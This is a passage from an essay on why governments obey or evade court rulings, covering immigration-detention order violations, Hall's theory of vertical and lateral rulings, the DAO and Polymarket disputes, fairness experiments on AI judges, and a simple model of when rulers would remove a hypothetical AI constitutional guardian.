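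The court's rank may also matter. A government that often wins on appeal has less reason to obey a district judge promptly, especially if the higher court may also limit any penalty. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in a dissent that the Supreme Court was rewarding noncompliance. Voters may also take a district judge less seriously, although the usual complaint that judges are partisan fits some of these cases badly. A Republican president appointed Schiltz, and Trump himself appointed Gallagher and Pulliam. In the AP review, Republican presidents had appointed 7 of the 29 judges who confirmed violations.

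These explanations are hard to separate because they overlap in the same cases. The detention orders were obscure and numerous, came from lower courts, and obstructed a policy that the president's supporters liked. The AP's cases vary more and include well-publicised disputes over foreign aid and the broadcaster Voice of America, in which overload is a less likely excuse. The government violated orders there too, and it backed down in only about a third of the 31 lawsuits. Publicity was not enough to secure prompt obedience in those cases, though it may have contributed when officials backed down.

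A fairer test would take detention orders from the same judges in the same weeks and compare those that reached the news before the compliance deadline with those that did not. Later coverage would not help, because a case often becomes news when the government disobeys.

### Compliance without voters

In the detention cases, the people who secured compliance were mostly judges and detainees' lawyers. The government said it learned from an email sent by lawyers on the asylum seeker's side in Gallagher's case that it had deported him. In New Jersey, some of the violations the government admitted were not in the case records. Without those admissions, the judges, let alone voters, would probably never have known about them.

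High public support for obeying courts therefore did not protect many detainees, but it may have discouraged more open defiance. Vice President JD Vance suggested that the president could ignore court orders, yet the White House told the AP that it would "continue to comply with lawful court rulings". Government lawyers usually denied that they had disobeyed orders, and did not claim a right to disobey them. They may have feared the public's reaction to such a claim, or damage to their careers and their standing with judges. We can't tell which from court records.

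We also cannot tell how many orders the administration would have violated if fewer Americans had supported the courts, because support was high throughout. Earlier administrations offer a partial comparison. Legal scholars and former judges told the AP that they could recall at most a few violations in a full presidential term, but they were relying on memory, and Parrillo's research shows that agencies disobeyed courts long before 2025.

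Researchers have also searched much harder for violations since then. Pompilio and Wittes used Anthropic's AI model Claude to write programs that searched federal court records for likely violations, and people then checked each case. Nobody seems to have searched the records of earlier administrations in the same way. More thorough searching is unlikely to explain 210 violated orders in one district in about two months, but it could make the national increase look larger than it was.

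## Rulings carried out without outside officials

Judges in Minnesota ordered ICE to release people, then had to wait for ICE to free them. Courts have more power when a government wants to punish someone for a crime, because the government normally needs a conviction first. If judges refuse to convict people for burning the flag, a law against flag burning has little effect, whatever voters and police officers think of it.

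The American political scientist Matthew Hall built a theory of judicial power on this difference. In *The Nature of Supreme Court Power* (2010), he examined when the Supreme Court's rulings change what people do. He found a large group of rulings that took effect even when the public strongly opposed them, which limits the public-support account.

### Vertical and lateral rulings

Hall calls a ruling vertical if lower courts can carry it out themselves, and lateral if anyone else has to help carry it out. Vertical rulings mostly concern criminal law, civil liability and the running of the courts, while lateral ones concern matters such as schools and government agencies. Lower-court judges rarely defy the Supreme Court, but elected officials have to think about their voters. Hall therefore expected public opposition to block lateral rulings and make little difference to vertical ones.

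He tested this on 57 important decisions from 1954 to 2006, grouped into 27 issues. According to a review by Paris (2013), Hall varied his measure by issue in *The Nature of Supreme Court Power*. He identified what each ruling was meant to change, such as the number of abortions, and looked for data on whether it had changed. He used national polls to find out how many people opposed the ruling. Hall reported the pattern below in his concluding chapter, *Neither the Sword nor the Purse, but the Keys*.

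| Who carries out the ruling | Little public opposition | Strong public opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Lower courts (vertical) | The Court tended to succeed | The Court tended to succeed |
| Other people (lateral) | The Court tended to succeed | The Court tended to fail |

*Roe v. Wade* is Hall's leading example of an unpopular vertical ruling. In 1973 the Court struck down a Texas law that made abortion a crime unless the pregnancy seriously threatened the woman's life. Most states had similar laws. Texas could enforce its law only by prosecuting people, and trial judges would now dismiss the charges. Doctors could therefore offer abortions in states where the ruling was unpopular, without waiting for legislators to repeal their laws.

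Legal abortions were already increasing nationally before *Roe* because New York and a few other states had relaxed their laws. This made it easy to underestimate the ruling's effect, as Hall thinks Gerald Rosenberg did in *The Hollow Hope*, which argued that courts can almost never produce significant social reform. Hall compared abortion rates and public opinion state by state and found that the ruling had a dramatic effect despite the opposition, a finding that convinced Paris.

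School desegregation, by contrast, depended on outside officials. In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954) the Court held that states could not segregate public schools by race. Judges could not end segregation by dismissing charges, because it did not depend on prosecuting anyone. School boards had to reassign pupils and teachers, and in the South they answered to white voters who mostly opposed the ruling. Ten years later, by Rosenberg's count, only 1.2 percent of Black children in the South were at school with white children.

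That share passed 90 percent in the early 1970s. By then Congress had passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and was sending schools federal money that they could lose if they stayed segregated, and courts had issued much stricter orders. Rosenberg had argued that courts can bring about change under certain conditions. *Dynamic, Regressive, or Obstructionist Courts*, by Dixon, summarises these conditions, which include that other people reward compliance or penalise disobedience, and that the market can carry out the ruling. The market condition fits *Roe* quite well, since private clinics provided most of the abortions. Hall and Rosenberg may therefore disagree less about how rulings take effect than about how often the conditions are met.

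The Court also succeeded with lateral rulings that few people opposed. Hall's chapter *Popular Lateral Issues* opens with the decisions that made states redraw their electoral districts. The old districts badly underrepresented people in growing cities, but the legislators who could redraw them had been elected from them. Hall concluded that a popular policy may still need pressure from judges. In the simplified game, these legislators stood to gain a large *b* from evasion, and they obeyed anyway. The public-support account can explain this, since a legislator who fought the ruling could expect little public support. But federal judges could also impose their own map when a legislature stalled, so these rulings did not depend entirely on people outside the courts.

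Judges' advantage in "vertical" cases comes from the government's need for their help rather than from their rank, although the name might suggest otherwise. On Hall's logic, an order to release an immigration detainee is lateral, even though detention involves locking people up. ICE can detain someone before any judge has considered the case, and its own officers control the person's release. Paris quotes Hall's point that the Court often holds the keys to the jails, but that doesn't apply to a detention centre that the executive can fill without a judge's approval.

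### Weak points in the evidence

The four categories average about seven issues each, for a total of 27, so reclassifying two or three could change the results. Hall's measure of opinion is also coarse. In *Statistical Analysis of Behavior Conformity*, an appendix to the book, he gives a ruling a popularity score of 1 if fewer than 30 percent of people opposed it, 0 if more than 70 percent did, and 0.5 otherwise. A ruling that 31 percent of people opposed gets the same score as one that 69 percent opposed. If no poll covered a ruling, Hall assumed that it faced little opposition.

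National polls can also miss local opposition that affects whether officials comply with a ruling. A school board in Alabama responds to voters in its own district, who may overwhelmingly reject a ruling that most Americans accept.

Hall's statistical model has a further limit. It predicts how closely people's behavior matches a ruling:

expected match = α + β₁ × lateral + β₂ × lateral × popularity

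"Lateral" is 1 for a lateral ruling and 0 for a vertical one. Suppose α is 80, β₁ is −60 and β₂ is 50. The predicted match is then 20 for a very unpopular lateral ruling, 45 for one of middling popularity and 70 for a popular one. For a vertical ruling, it is always 80, however many people object, because the equation multiplies popularity by zero. The assumption that opinion makes no difference to vertical rulings is therefore built into the model, so the model can't be used to test it.

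The evidence for that half of the theory comes from the individual cases in Hall's chapter *Unpopular Vertical Issues*. Hall found that the Court got its way in every one, including some in which polls showed overwhelming opposition. The result is striking, but it would be stronger if he had also shown that unpopular vertical rulings succeeded as fully as popular ones.

Paris accepted most of Hall's findings but worried about what his measures leave out. The Court's rulings on police searches and questioning clearly changed how police and prosecutors work. But the Court later made many exceptions to the warrant requirement, and police learned to ask suspects to "consent" to searches and found ways around the rules on questioning. *Roe* could stop a state from jailing doctors who performed abortions, but it could not ensure that any were available. Paris pointed out that several states had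 only one abortion provider left by the time he wrote.

Paris reviewed Hall's book alongside Martin Sweet's *Merely Judgment*, which reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Sweet studied what happened after the Court struck down a programme in Richmond, Virginia, in 1989 that reserved some city contracts for businesses owned by members of minority groups. He found 60 lawsuits against similar programmes elsewhere. Judges reached a constitutional ruling in 36 of them and struck down the programme in 31. Yet governments kept or re-enacted hundreds of such programmes, and Sweet argued that officials often avoid compliance by preventing challenges from reaching a ruling.

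Paris thought Sweet's own three cities were evidence against him. Philadelphia fought in court and lost its programme. Portland, Oregon, negotiated with the contractors who had been suing and ended up with a much smaller scheme for contracts of up to $200,000, most of which went to white-owned firms. Miami kept its law but ignored it, so a count of surviving laws would make the city look defiant when it had given in. Similarly, counting the legislative vetoes that Congress kept passing does not show how many of them agencies obeyed.

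All these studies begin with rulings the Court chose to make, so they have the same selection problem as other compliance records. Hall's next study addressed this problem by examining when judges hold back.

### A court that expects to be obeyed

If justices follow public opinion because they fear disobedience, they should follow it most closely where they depend on elected officials. Hall (2014) tested this in *The Semiconstrained Court* by comparing vertical and lateral cases. He examined whether the justices' votes became more liberal or conservative along with the public's general mood and the ideology of Congress. He then did a similar analysis of the Court's decisions to strike down federal laws.

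Both analyses supported the theory. Outside pressure had the strongest effect in important lateral cases. Justices were less constrained in vertical cases, because they could expect lower courts to carry out the ruling, and in unimportant ones, because few people were likely to object. In a summary for a London School of Economics website, *The Supreme Court is constrained by public opinion*, Hall wrote that such pressure matters in only a small part of the Court's work. He quoted Justice Clarence Thomas, who dismissed outside pressure over the Affordable Care Act as "just noise". On Hall's evidence, that may be fair for most cases, but not for those that get the most attention.

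The simplified game explains why, since the court in it strikes down a law only if compliance is likely enough. In a vertical case, compliance is almost certain whatever the public thinks, so the judges can rule as they like. In a lateral case, compliance depends partly on the public, so the judges have to consider public opinion before they rule. A court that is sure of being obeyed can therefore protect an unpopular defendant more easily, but there is also less to stop it from making an unpopular mistake.

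Casillas, Enns and Wohlfarth (2011), in *How Public Opinion Constrains the U.S. Supreme Court*, found that public opinion influenced the Court most in cases that attracted little attention. This raises doubts about Hall's explanation, because few people are likely to resist a ruling they have never heard of. Enns and Wohlfarth note that researchers analysing the Court's results by term, by justice and by case have reached competing conclusions about how much public opinion matters. Ballingrud (2018) adds that studies of lateral cases had not looked closely at individual justices or at how the Court words its opinions when it fears disobedience.

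Hall's result may also be due partly to how public mood is measured. The measure mainly reflects how active people want government to be, which has more to do with schools and agencies than with the rules of evidence in criminal trials. Justices might therefore seem to follow the public more closely in lateral cases even if they did not fear disobedience.

Lower courts can carry out a vertical ruling without public support, but support still affects how long the ruling lasts. Congress can limit which cases federal courts hear, and presidents and senators choose new justices. These powers can undo a vertical ruling as easily as a lateral one. *Roe*'s opponents did not need to disobey it, because they could help elect politicians who would appoint different justices. They did this for decades and eventually won in *Dobbs*.

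### The DAO

Vertical rulings still need people, mostly judges, to carry them out. Some online systems go further and use software to carry out decisions. In 2016, one of these systems produced a result that most users who expressed an opinion refused to accept.

Ethereum is a public ledger, launched in 2015, that records who owns a digital currency called ether. Thousands of computers keep copies of it and follow the same rules for updating them. People can also store programs on it, known as smart contracts, which hold money and pay it out when set conditions are met, without needing approval from a bank or official.

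The DAO was an investment fund built from such programs. In the spring of 2016 it sold tokens to investors for about 12 million ether, then worth around $150 million, and token holders would vote on which projects to fund. Under its published terms, the code prevailed over any description of it in ordinary language, so investors had agreed in advance to be bound by the code.

Members who disliked the fund's choices could withdraw their share into a new fund. But the program sent the ether before it reduced the member's recorded balance. On 17 June somebody used a second program to request the money again before the first withdrawal had finished. The recorded balance had not yet changed, so The DAO paid again, and kept doing so. The attacker moved about 3.6 million ether, worth $50 million or more, into a fund of his own. Volunteers later used the same flaw to move most of the remaining ether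 out of his reach.

The program had run exactly as written. An anonymous letter, supposedly from the attacker, claimed that he was entitled to the ether under the fund's terms. But the code made him wait about four weeks before he could spend it, which gave everyone else time to respond.

Developers proposed a software update that would freeze the money, but dropped it when researchers found that it would leave the network open to attack. They then proposed changing the ledger itself to move the ether to a new contract where investors could collect refunds. In an informal vote weighted by ether held, 87 percent of the vote favoured the change, though the votes represented only about a twentieth of all ether.

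The change took effect on 20 July. It moved the money as if the fund's code had never given it to the attacker, though the attack remained in the ledger's history. Nobody could force people to install the new software, but most did. A minority kept running the old version because they thought a ledger was not worth having if its users could alter it after an unwelcome result. This left two ledgers with the same history up to that day. The majority's kept the name Ethereum, and the old one became known as Ethereum Classic. Anyone who had owned ten ether before the split now owned ten on each ledger, and the attacker still had the stolen money on the old one.

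The case offers suggestive but limited evidence about constitutional enforcement. Like a self-executing ruling, the payment needed no official's cooperation. It still did not last, because the code had authority only while people ran it, and they could agree to run different code. They faced the coordination problem that Weingast described among citizens. A ledger is valuable mainly because others use it, so each person had to guess which version everyone else would choose.

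But no judge had interpreted a rule, and nobody in power was trying to escape one. Many users thought they were correcting a programming mistake, and some were getting their own money back. This doesn't tell us whether they would have overridden a decision they disliked but thought the code's authors had intended. They also changed the rules openly and gave a reason, which is closer to amending a constitution after losing a case than to disobeying a court.

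### A disputed bet on Ukraine

A dispute on Polymarket in March 2025 ended the other way. Polymarket is a website where people bet on future events by trading shares that pay $1 if the event happens. Smart contracts hold the money, but somebody has to report what happened. A user proposes the answer and puts down a deposit, and others can challenge it. If the challenge continues, the holders of a separate digital token called UMA vote on the answer, and those who own more tokens get more votes. The contracts then pay the winners.

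One market let people bet on whether Ukraine would agree to President Trump's proposed minerals deal before April. People traded about $7 million on it, though they lost less than that, since the same shares can change hands many times. UMA holders voted "yes" in late March and the contracts paid out, although the two governments did not sign a deal until 30 April.

Users who had bet on "no" complained that one large holder had used three accounts to cast about 5 million tokens, roughly a quarter of the votes. Others blamed careless voting more than manipulation. A quarter of the votes could not decide the outcome alone, but under UMA's rules, people who vote with the minority lose tokens. Someone who thinks the answer is "no" but expects a large holder to push it to "yes" therefore has a reason to vote "yes".

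Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations and its own guidance on the market. But it refused to give refunds because it did not consider the episode a market failure, and nobody reversed the decision. The company promised better safeguards. In August UMA restricted who could propose answers to Polymarket questions, but its token holders kept the power to settle disputes.

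This case resembles a constitutional court more than The DAO does in one respect, because people had to judge whether a disputed condition had been met. Their decision then took effect without the losers' consent and stood despite their anger. But the voters were deciding a question of fact about a bet, they could own shares in the outcome, and no government lost any power. The case shows that a self-executing decision can stand with little support from the people it harms when nobody able to reverse it wants to. It doesn't show whether the decision would have stood if the losers had included a president with an army.

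The traders who lost money on Polymarket were also fairly few and scattered, while The DAO's investors included many people whom Ethereum's developers and users knew or cared about. The DAO held roughly a seventh of all ether, so a thief who kept a large part of it could have caused trouble for everyone who used the ledger, whereas a $7 million market was a small part of Polymarket's business.

### Leaving instead of accepting

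Courts need the losers to put up with unwelcome rulings because the losers usually stay in the country. People who dislike an online system's decisions can leave, so the system depends less on their loyalty. Ethereum's majority did not have to persuade the minority to accept the refund, because the minority could carry on without the majority.

Leaving can also make support hard to interpret. Suppose 70 of a ledger's 100 users accept a decision and 30 reject it. If those 30 leave, a later survey would find that all the remaining users accept the decision, although nobody has changed their mind. In a country, where leaving is harder, the survey would still find the 30 opponents.

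Users can restrain whoever runs a system by threatening to leave, because a ledger without users is worth very little. This threat replaces some of the pressure that voters put on a government. It works best when people can take what they own with them, as they could when Ethereum split. A Polymarket user who lost the minerals bet could only refuse to bet again, and the winners kept the money. Even on a ledger, leaving has a cost. Ethereum Classic has always been worth much less than Ethereum because most users and businesses chose Ethereum.

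Citizens have far less freedom to leave. An emigrant needs another country to take her in, and may have to leave her job and family and lose the right to vote where she grew up. People can move more easily between states in a federation, and companies can move money abroad, so some governments face this pressure. But those who most need a court's protection, such as prisoners and the poor, are often least able to leave.

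A country also cannot split as Ethereum did. When Ethereum's users split, both groups got a complete copy of the ledger, including everyone's balance on that day. Citizens who disagree about a ruling cannot copy the land, the treasury and the police.

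## Experiments on how people judge AI adjudicators

Unlike an established court, a new AI guardian would not have had time to build loyalty among the people it ruled against. It would start with whatever people already think of machines that judge. Researchers have studied these opinions mainly by describing a legal decision to people, varying who or what made it, and asking how fair it was.

### Human, machine and hybrid courts

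*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants read about a decision on sentencing, bail or arbitration. Depending on the version, the decision-maker was a human, an algorithm, or a human who saw an algorithm's recommendation but kept the final say. The researchers also varied whether the human's review was thorough or brief (Hermstrüwer, 2026).

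People thought the algorithm was less fair than the human. The gap disappeared when a human had the final say, even if that person had barely looked at the case. Courts that checked the algorithm more carefully did not get better ratings. Chen and colleagues warned that this could lead to "human-washing", in which a nominal human check makes a flawed algorithm acceptable to the public.

People may see the human as the one who decides, and so rate a judge who uses a computer much like any other judge. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies and found that people tend to support AI more when it assists human judgment than when it replaces it. People can also rely on their trust in an institution when they judge the AI it uses. If this explains the hybrid court's good rating, the rating reflects people's views of human courts and is weak evidence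 of support for AI.

People may also want whoever exercises public power to have a recognised right to it. *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) describes a German constitutional rule that officials who exercise public power must get their posts through a chain of decisions that leads back through parliament to the voters. A judge who follows an algorithm's advice still holds such a post, but it is hard to see how an algorithm acting alone could.

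A smaller experiment had similar results. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, told 264 people that a legal decision came from a human, an AI system or both together. People rated the AI judge's procedure and treatment of those involved as less fair than the human's, and rated the hybrid about the same as the human. If the three groups were equal in size, each had only 88 people, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference between hybrid and human judges. The larger study is better evidence that the difference is small.

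Chen and colleagues found that giving a human the final say closed the gap completely among White and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals. The researchers had earlier described the racial difference differently. In *ACLE Seminar*, an abstract about a single experiment, Langenbach (2025) reported that the gap was smaller among Black participants than among White ones. Hermstrüwer later emphasised that Black participants rated hybrid courts as less fair than White participants did.

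These findings can all be true together. For example, White participants might rate a human court 5, an algorithm 4 and a hybrid 5, while Black liberals rate them 4.6, 4 and 4.3. Black liberals would then have a smaller gap between the human court and the algorithm, the hybrid would close only half of that gap, and they would rate the hybrid lower than White participants do. But the published result concerns a subgroup defined by both race and politics, so it is less certain than the main finding. If it holds up, this may be because a human's approval means less to people who already doubt human judges.

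### The size of the gap and ways to narrow it

Two earlier experiments give some idea of how large the gap is. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia told participants about a man named John Smith, who wanted a refund for a camera, bail on a drugs charge or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. He lost in every version. The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John got a hearing, and whether anyone could follow how the decision-maker reached the result.

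Innovation Origins, a technology news site, reported average fairness scores that appear to come from this research. Human judges scored 4.4 out of 7 and AI judges slightly below 4. Even the human judges scored only just above the middle of the scale, perhaps because John always lost.

Participants had no obvious reason to think the algorithm would make more mistakes than the human. In the bail story, they read that the decision-maker, human or machine, could predict "to a very high degree of accuracy" whether John would flee or commit another crime. They may have found this harder to believe of an algorithm, or they may have objected to a machine making such decisions no matter how accurate it was.

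The researchers wrote in a summary for the New York State Bar Association (2024) that hearings and understandable decisions reduced the gap in perceived fairness between AI and human judges. According to Innovation Origins, people saw an AI judge that held a hearing and gave an understandable decision as just as fair as a human judge who did neither. This doesn't show that people would see the two as equally fair if both did these things. Still, a machine might be able to offer many more hearings than human judges can.

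An AI guardian's decisions would be harder to make understandable in the way this experiment required. Participants read that the decision followed a flowchart, so anyone could work out how much each factor mattered and what would have changed the result. A guardian built on a large language model could write a clear opinion, but the opinion might not describe how the model reached its decision.

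Written reasons may still help. Henning and Langenbach (2024) used data from 4,250 participants in three scenarios about public decision-making, and concluded in *Bridging the Human-AI Fairness Gap* that giving reasons makes such decisions seem fairer.

A fairness gap of 0.4 points may have little effect on acceptance. Assuming the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the gap is about 0.3 standard deviations. If Tyler and Rasinski's account of the Supreme Court also held for machines, with the same correlations (0.42 between fairness and loyalty, 0.15 between loyalty and acceptance), the gap would lower loyalty by about 0.13 standard deviations and acceptance by about 0.02.

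These correlations may not apply to machines. Gibson thought people judged the Court to be fair because they were already loyal to it. Nobody has had time to become loyal to an AI guardian, so people would have to base their judgments of its fairness on something else, such as their general opinion of AI.

### What people would let a machine decide

People's opinions of AI judges also depend on the dispute. Fujita and Watamura (2026), in *Psychological Features of Dispute Content and Public Acceptance of AI*, asked 1,384 Japanese participants how acceptable it would be for AI to decide 46 legal disputes. The disputes fell into two groups. Participants strongly preferred human judges for disputes about personal relationships. They were more open to AI in disputes about institutions and procedures, though they still preferred humans in most of them. A second study with 596 people found the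 same two groups.

The second Japanese study varied how emotionally involving the dispute was and found that this affected whether people would accept AI. Constitutional cases can vary in the same way. Few people would feel personally involved in a dispute over whether a minister may withhold money from a public broadcaster, which is about institutions and procedures. The crucifix case was also about the limits of state power, but many Bavarians felt strongly about it. A guardian might therefore have the least support in the cases where a government is most tempted to defy it.

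People's expectations of AI were the strongest predictor of acceptance in that study, accounting for about a quarter of the variation. This is not very surprising, because expecting AI to judge well is close to accepting it as a judge.

People can doubt that AI is fair and still want to use it. In the survey for *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), average agreement that AI recommendations are trustworthy, fair and unbiased was 2.92 out of 5, just below the midpoint. Average agreement that the benefits of AI outweigh its risks was higher, at about 3.3, both for legal consultation and for mediation, where a neutral party helps people settle a dispute. These uses differ from constitutional rulings, which people can't simply reject as they can legal advice or a proposed settlement.

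*The Rule of Law or the Rule of Robots* tested AI as a clerk who does legal research for a judge. It surveyed 2,246 people in Kenya, where courts have a backlog of about 500,000 cases. In one story, the government has banned motorcycle taxis from shopping malls to protect shoppers, and a man named Martin rides one into a mall to stop a violent attack. The court decides whether he broke the rule, using research from either a person or "a special computer program".

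Kenyan participants considered the court's decision no less legitimate when a program had done the research. This extends the evidence on hybrid courts beyond the United States and Europe, although some of them may have pictured something more like a search engine than an AI system that recommends a verdict.

Participants in most of these studies had nothing to lose from the decision they judged. In *Judged by Robots*, Locci and Massoni (2025) ran an experiment with real money. In each round, each of four players received 200 points and chose how many to put into a shared project. Every point contributed gave half a point to all four players. The group did best if everyone contributed everything, but each player was tempted to keep points and benefit from what the others gave. Anyone who contributed less than 200 lost points as a punishment and could choose whether a computer or a human observer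 imposed it.

Players who had seriously broken the rule preferred the computer when they weren't sure how severe the punishment would be. In one version, someone who had contributed 100 points would lose either 95 or 150. The computer chose between these at random, for an average loss of 122.5, while the observer could choose either. A player who expected the observer to be angry had good reason to choose the computer, even if he didn't think it was fairer.

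The fairness ratings support this explanation. Players generally rated the computer and the human about equally fair, but rated the human fairer for choosing the milder penalty. They may therefore have preferred the computer because they expected to lose less, not because they respected its authority. A government that had broken the constitution would have no such reason to prefer an AI guardian that always ruled against violations.

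### Measuring legitimacy on Facebook

In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) used Gibson's approach to measuring courts' legitimacy to study how Facebook decides whether to remove posts. They showed American Facebook users a series of posts, each with a randomly assigned decision that they attributed to a paid contractor, an algorithm, an expert panel or a jury of users. They asked whether the users found the process trustworthy and neutral, whether they supported its existence, and whether it should have the power to make such decisions.

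Participants saw expert panels as more legitimate than algorithms or juries, even though many did not really understand what the panels were experts in. This fits Bassok's argument that people defer to judges as experts. The algorithm did not gain the same legitimacy, although people saw it as impartial. In written comments, some participants said they would accept its decisions only under conditions such as human oversight.

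The algorithm's weaker rating may have been due as much to Facebook as to automation. Pan and colleagues assumed that the algorithm was not really independent of the company, and many users probably thought the same. An AI guardian might have more legitimacy than Facebook's algorithm if people believed the government could not control it, since a reputation for independence also seems to help courts.

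Whether people agreed with the decision mattered more than who had made it, which is a problem for a measure of diffuse support. People may have had no lasting loyalty to any of these processes, so they had only the decision to go on. Or asking about an institution right after showing one of its decisions may mostly measure the reaction to that decision.

An experiment described by Engel suggests that people can care about outcomes even when they seem to care about procedure. Participants earned money from tedious work and were supposed to pay 30 percent of their earnings in tax, which went to organisations from a list of ten. They could pay for a say in which organisations received the money. The more influence they could have, the more they paid for it and the more honestly they paid their tax. But most also expected others to choose organisations they liked, so Engel concluded that participants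 mainly wanted influence to get their preferred result.

Later experiments on AI judges have mostly asked about fairness, as Chen et al. and Demir et al. did, instead of using Gibson's measures. The Kenyan survey asked only whether a particular decision was legitimate. We can't tell from these answers whether people would want to keep an AI court after it had made several decisions they disliked.

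### From bail decisions to constitutional rulings

None of these experiments tests how people would react to a machine that overruled their government. When an algorithm refuses John Smith bail, the decision favors the police and prosecutors. The story about Martin is slightly closer to such a test, since a court that clears him rules against the state, but the government loses nothing it cares about.

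Party loyalty would affect how people judge an AI's ruling against a president. His supporters might object to the AI much more strongly than people object to an algorithm that sets bail, while his opponents might overlook their doubts about AI. Democrats may have done something similar when they became less worried about the Supreme Court's power under a Republican president.

In a real dispute, the losing government would also argue back. A president might say that the judges had simply signed what a computer wrote. Participants who read that a human had briefly reviewed an algorithm's recommendation heard no such complaint. Complaints like this shifted opinion in Montgomery and colleagues' experiment, so hybrid courts might lose their good ratings in practice.

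Average ratings also don't show how many people would defend an AI guardian. As with the Supreme Court, a loyal minority might do most of the work of punishing those who defy it.

Most participants also judged an unnamed algorithm with no record and no known views. Real AI systems give different answers to moral questions. Engel reports an experiment that gave four language models three moral dilemmas about killing one person to save several. In two of the dilemmas, Claude was very hesitant to kill the one person, while the other three models were willing. If people learned which model a guardian used, they might argue about the choice of model much as they now argue about who appoints judges.

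Familiarity with AI has not removed the fairness gap so far. Chen and colleagues still found it in a study published in July 2026, years after chatbots became common. Opinions may change as people get used to AI, but those opinions could get worse. Pan and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people are excessively averse to algorithms' mistakes, so one conspicuous error might damage an AI guardian more than it would damage a court.

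Researchers could address the constitutional question more directly by adapting Driscoll, Krehbiel and Nelson's lockdown experiment. Participants would read that a human court, an AI guardian or a court advised by AI had struck down a government policy, and that the government had either obeyed or gone ahead anyway. Researchers would then ask how they would vote, and use the answers to estimate the public cost *c* of defying each kind of court. To measure lasting loyalty, researchers would have to follow the same people through several rulings, including some they disliked, and ask each time whether they wanted to get rid of the guardian.

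## Would an AI guardian need public support or weaken it?

How much an AI guardian would need public support depends mostly on whether officials have to carry out its rulings. If they do, the guardian needs public support to make them obey, as a court does. If the rulings take effect automatically, support matters when somebody tries to remove the guardian. Nobody seems to have given an AI system this role yet, so the evidence comes from models, the record of courts and experiments on other subjects.

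### A guardian that depends on officials

Suppose a guardian rules that a minister must pay the public broadcaster, and treasury staff have to release the money. As with a court, the government evades the ruling when *b* > *p* × *c*. An AI guardian could change the chance of discovery, *p*, and the public cost, *c*.

An AI guardian could raise *p* by comparing every payment and regulation with its past rulings and publishing any breach the same day. It would probably have noticed at once that Germany's 1994 party finance law restored the payment the court had struck down. But constitutional lawyers and fifteen members of parliament noticed too, and the law passed anyway. It isn't enough for experts to notice a breach, because voters then have to hear about it and believe it happened.

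Suppose experts detect 40 percent of evasions, and voters hear about and believe 30 percent of those. Then *p*, the share of all evasions that voters hear about and believe, is 0.12. A guardian that detected every evasion would raise *p* only to 0.3. A government that gained 4 by evading and would lose 10 if voters believed it had evaded would still evade, because its expected loss would be 3.

Better detection should help most where outsiders can't see the evidence. In New Jersey, some violations of detention orders became known only because the government admitted them. An AI guardian connected to the detention records might have found those violations, but the government keeps the records and could cut off access or enter false dates.

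A new guardian would also start with little public loyalty, and people rate algorithms as less fair than human judges. If it doubled *p* from 0.3 to 0.6 but halved *c* from 10 to 5, the expected penalty would still be 3. Having a human court make the rulings and an AI system track compliance might therefore work better, since people could remain loyal to the court. Even without AI, Costa Rica's agencies obeyed about two months sooner once their court announced that it was monitoring them.

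Designers would also have to decide whether the guardian should avoid rulings that it expects the government to ignore. A court in the simplified game does this by upholding the law in question. A guardian that never did so would be openly disobeyed more often than such a court, and each case might encourage the next official to disobey. But if the guardian did avoid such rulings, a government could get more leeway by appearing ready to defy it.

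### Removing a guardian that acts by itself

Officials cannot disobey a self-executing ruling, so a government that wants its way has to switch the guardian off, rewrite it or disconnect it from the payment system. The inequality then applies to that decision, and rulers remove the guardian when

*B* > *r* + *s* × *c*.

*B* is what they gain by being rid of it, and *r* is what they lose because removal is technically difficult. *s* is the chance that the public recognizes the removal as a removal, and *c* is what they lose with the public if it does. The inequality is an illustration, not a research finding, and its numbers are invented. In the table, *B* is always 30.

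| Technical difficulty *r* | Visibility *s* | Public cost *c* | *r* + *s* × *c* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.9 | 15 | 33.5 | Guardian survives |
| 20 | 0.9 | 7.5 | 26.75 | Rulers remove it |
| 20 | 0.2 | 15 | 23 | Rulers remove it |
| 40 | 0.9 | 0 | 40 | Guardian survives |
| 40 | 0.9 | −10 | 31 | Guardian survives |

When *r* is 20 and *s* is 0.9, the public penalty for removing the guardian must be at least about 11 to protect it. If the rulers can pass off the removal as a software update, so that *s* is 0.2, the penalty must be at least 50.

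*B* will usually be much larger than *b*, because it covers every ruling the guardian might make while the rulers hold power. A government that would gain 4 from each of eight blocked policies has a *B* of 32, even if none of them alone is worth a fight. With a court, it could quietly evade the one or two rulings that hurt most and obey the rest. A self-executing guardian doesn't allow this, so the government has more reason to get rid of the guardian entirely.

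On the other hand, removal is harder to hide than a redrafted payment formula, and citizens can coordinate around a single conspicuous act, as in Weingast's model. But people don't always punish what they can see. Most Salvadorans supported President Bukele after he dismissed their constitutional judges.

The technical difficulty also depends on people. The DAO's code lost its authority when most users installed different software, and a guardian would also run on machines that somebody owns and maintains. If ten engineers control access, *r* depends largely on whether the government can replace or frighten them. Hall found that unpopular rulings could take effect when courts didn't need officials outside the judiciary to carry them out, but politicians could still appoint different judges.

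When *r* is 40, the guardian survives with no public support. It survives even if voters would reward its removal with a benefit of 10, as in the last row, so the public could want it gone and be unable to remove it.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers this a serious problem even if the guardian rules well. He draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if someone has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, whether or not that person uses it. Rost therefore requires that human institutions be able to override or dissolve an AI authority. This requirement lowers *r*, so the guardian needs public support again.

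A constitution could make *r* depend on how people try to remove the guardian. It might let a referendum remove the guardian easily but make removal very hard for a minister acting alone. Many constitutions already protect courts similarly, by requiring more than an ordinary vote to change the courts' powers. But somebody would have to decide whether a referendum was genuine, and a ruler who controlled that decision could get around the protection.

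### What people may lose when a guardian enforces the rules

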